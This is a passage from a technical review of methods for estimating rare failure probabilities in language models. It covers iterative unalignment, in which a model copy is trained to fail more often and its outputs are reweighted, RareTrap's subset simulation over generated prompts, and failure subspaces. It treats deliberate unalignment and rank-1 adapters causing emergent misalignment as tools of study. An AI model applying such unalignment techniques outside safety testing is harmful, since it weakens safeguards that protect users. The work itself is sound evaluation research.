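Finding a steering direction requires examples of the behaviour, which a tester may not have if the behaviour is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this requirement by training a copy of the model to fail more often. They then sample from the copy and reweight its outputs.

Failures are too rare at first to train on, so the training rewards a *surrogate*, a quantity that tends to rise as failure approaches. If the failure is that a certain word appears in the output, the surrogate is that word's average log-probability across steps. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command alone. The copy would then make many attempts without the permissions, but these only waste samples. A surrogate that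 leaves out some routes to the failure is worse, because the copy may then hardly ever take them.

Making failures common is only half of the task. If r is the share of the copy's outputs that fail, the variance of the estimate from N samples, divided by the square of the true probability, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here χ² measures how unevenly the copy has raised the probabilities of different failing outputs. It is zero if the copy raised them all by the same factor, however large. Small differences compound because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 tokens gives a weight of about 9,100.

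During training, Yang and colleagues penalise the copy for moving away from the original model's token probabilities. They raise the penalty whenever a few outputs carry most of the total weight and lower it when the weights are even. The copy may still miss some kinds of failure, because a failing output that is never sampled cannot affect the weights they monitor.

The tests covered more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were a chosen token appearing within 10 to 50 tokens of output. For these events, a reference value is easy to compute from ordinary runs. In each run, the tester adds up the probability that the model assigns to the token at each step until the token appears or the output ends. The average of these sums over many runs approaches the true probability.

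For such events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including training. With 128 samples from GPT-2 per estimate, 95 percent of estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These events are much rarer than those Angell and colleagues could verify, but the failures are of a simpler kind and the surrogate fits them closely.

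Yang and colleagues argue that engineering's few-parameter methods are hard to apply to text, because each token's probabilities depend on everything before it. Their search covers a very large space of weight changes, but the changes it finds could still be simple, since a rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment. The singular values of the change in each weight matrix would show whether a few directions account for most of it, as in Pan and colleagues' study of safety training. That would be evidence about how to cause a failure, and so about the control claim.

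### A space of prompts with few dimensions by design

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also work in a space with few dimensions, but they impose it on the prompts. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the text of a model's answers. It starts with a list z of D independent standard Gaussian numbers and turns it into a prompt with the help of a second, open model called the surrogate. (This has nothing to do with the surrogates in Yang and colleagues' method.) For each position ℓ in the prompt, it computes

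e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z.

Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings, which typically have far more than D entries. Q is a random matrix that maps the D numbers into the embedding space, and R_ℓ is a different random rotation for each position. RareTrap replaces each e_ℓ with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the model under test. The random matrices stay fixed, so the same z always gives the same prompt.

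Eshra and colleagues studied two ways a model can waste computing power, which are giving very long answers and repeating itself. They estimate the probability of each with *subset simulation*, the engineering method that iCEred was compared with on the steel plate. Like multilevel splitting, it keeps the most severe cases at each stage and generates more samples like them. If each stage keeps a tenth of the samples, and 30 percent pass the final threshold after two stages, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003.

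They applied this to ten open-weight models and, for long answers only, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, though using so few limits how rare a behaviour the method can measure. Two stages of 100 evaluations, each keeping a tenth, can reach probabilities of about one in 100, and each further factor of ten takes roughly another 100 evaluations.

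The probabilities refer to prompts made from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment. The probabilities also depend on the surrogate, because a different set of embeddings produces different prompts. Researchers can still use the probabilities to compare models on the same artificial distribution.

They also don't provide evidence for a failure subspace. D numbers determine the whole prompt, so every failure set depends on at most D coordinates for any model, even a network with random weights. For the steel plate, by contrast, a few directions might not have been enough, and iCEred showed that they were.

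RareTrap's setting could be used to find out whether severe answers depend on only a few of the D coordinates. The gradient method would not work, because small changes in z usually leave every token the same, and when a token does change, it changes abruptly. Comparing severe cases with ordinary ones could work, but any direction found this way would depend on the random matrices and might not be meaningful for prompts that people write.

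### Where a computed failure subspace would help

The threshold example shows how much a known direction could save. Suppose a tester shifts the sampling distribution along an estimate of w, by the best distance for that estimate, and reweights the results. A short calculation gives the number of samples needed for a relative error of 10 percent:

| Direction | Failures needed to find it from the difference of means | Samples needed for the estimate |
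|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary sampling) | None | 74,000 |
| Cosine 0.72 with w | 100 | 12,000 |
| Cosine 0.96 with w | 1,000 | 800 |
| w itself | Not exactly recoverable from a finite sample | 330 |

In the second row, collecting 100 failures by ordinary sampling already takes about 74,000 samples, which is enough to estimate the probability to within 10 percent without using a failure direction. A failure subspace can therefore save work only if it is found with less computation, for example from gradients, near-failures or examples that a red team has already found, or if it is reused for many later estimates.

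Steering would benefit most directly from a computed subspace. Angell and colleagues use one direction for each behaviour, but a subspace could supply several when a failure has more than one cause. A tester could then divide the samples among the directions to cover every cause.

Multilevel splitting could use the subspace to avoid its weakest assumption. Parulekar and Liu have 65,536 activations, which are far too few to learn the joint distribution of 512 coordinates but plenty for two or three. If failure depends only on those two or three, the distribution of the others doesn't matter. The sampler would still have to extrapolate beyond the most extreme activations in the data, as the comparison between the Gaussian and Student's t distributions shows.

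The best way to use the structure is less obvious for QLD. A tester should divide the failure subspace between the two parts, because recombination doesn't help if one part contains all of it. For example, if failure depends on the sum of two independent coordinates, each part should contain one.

Searches over text could target a coordinate at an earlier layer instead of the final logit, as Graham and colleagues did with their detector for audit logs. The same coordinate could be the surrogate in iterative unalignment, because it is differentiable and may vary long before the model fails. Its coverage would be critical, because if it responded to only one of the 50 triggers in the earlier variant, the samples would contain no failures from the other 49, and the weights could look steady as a result.
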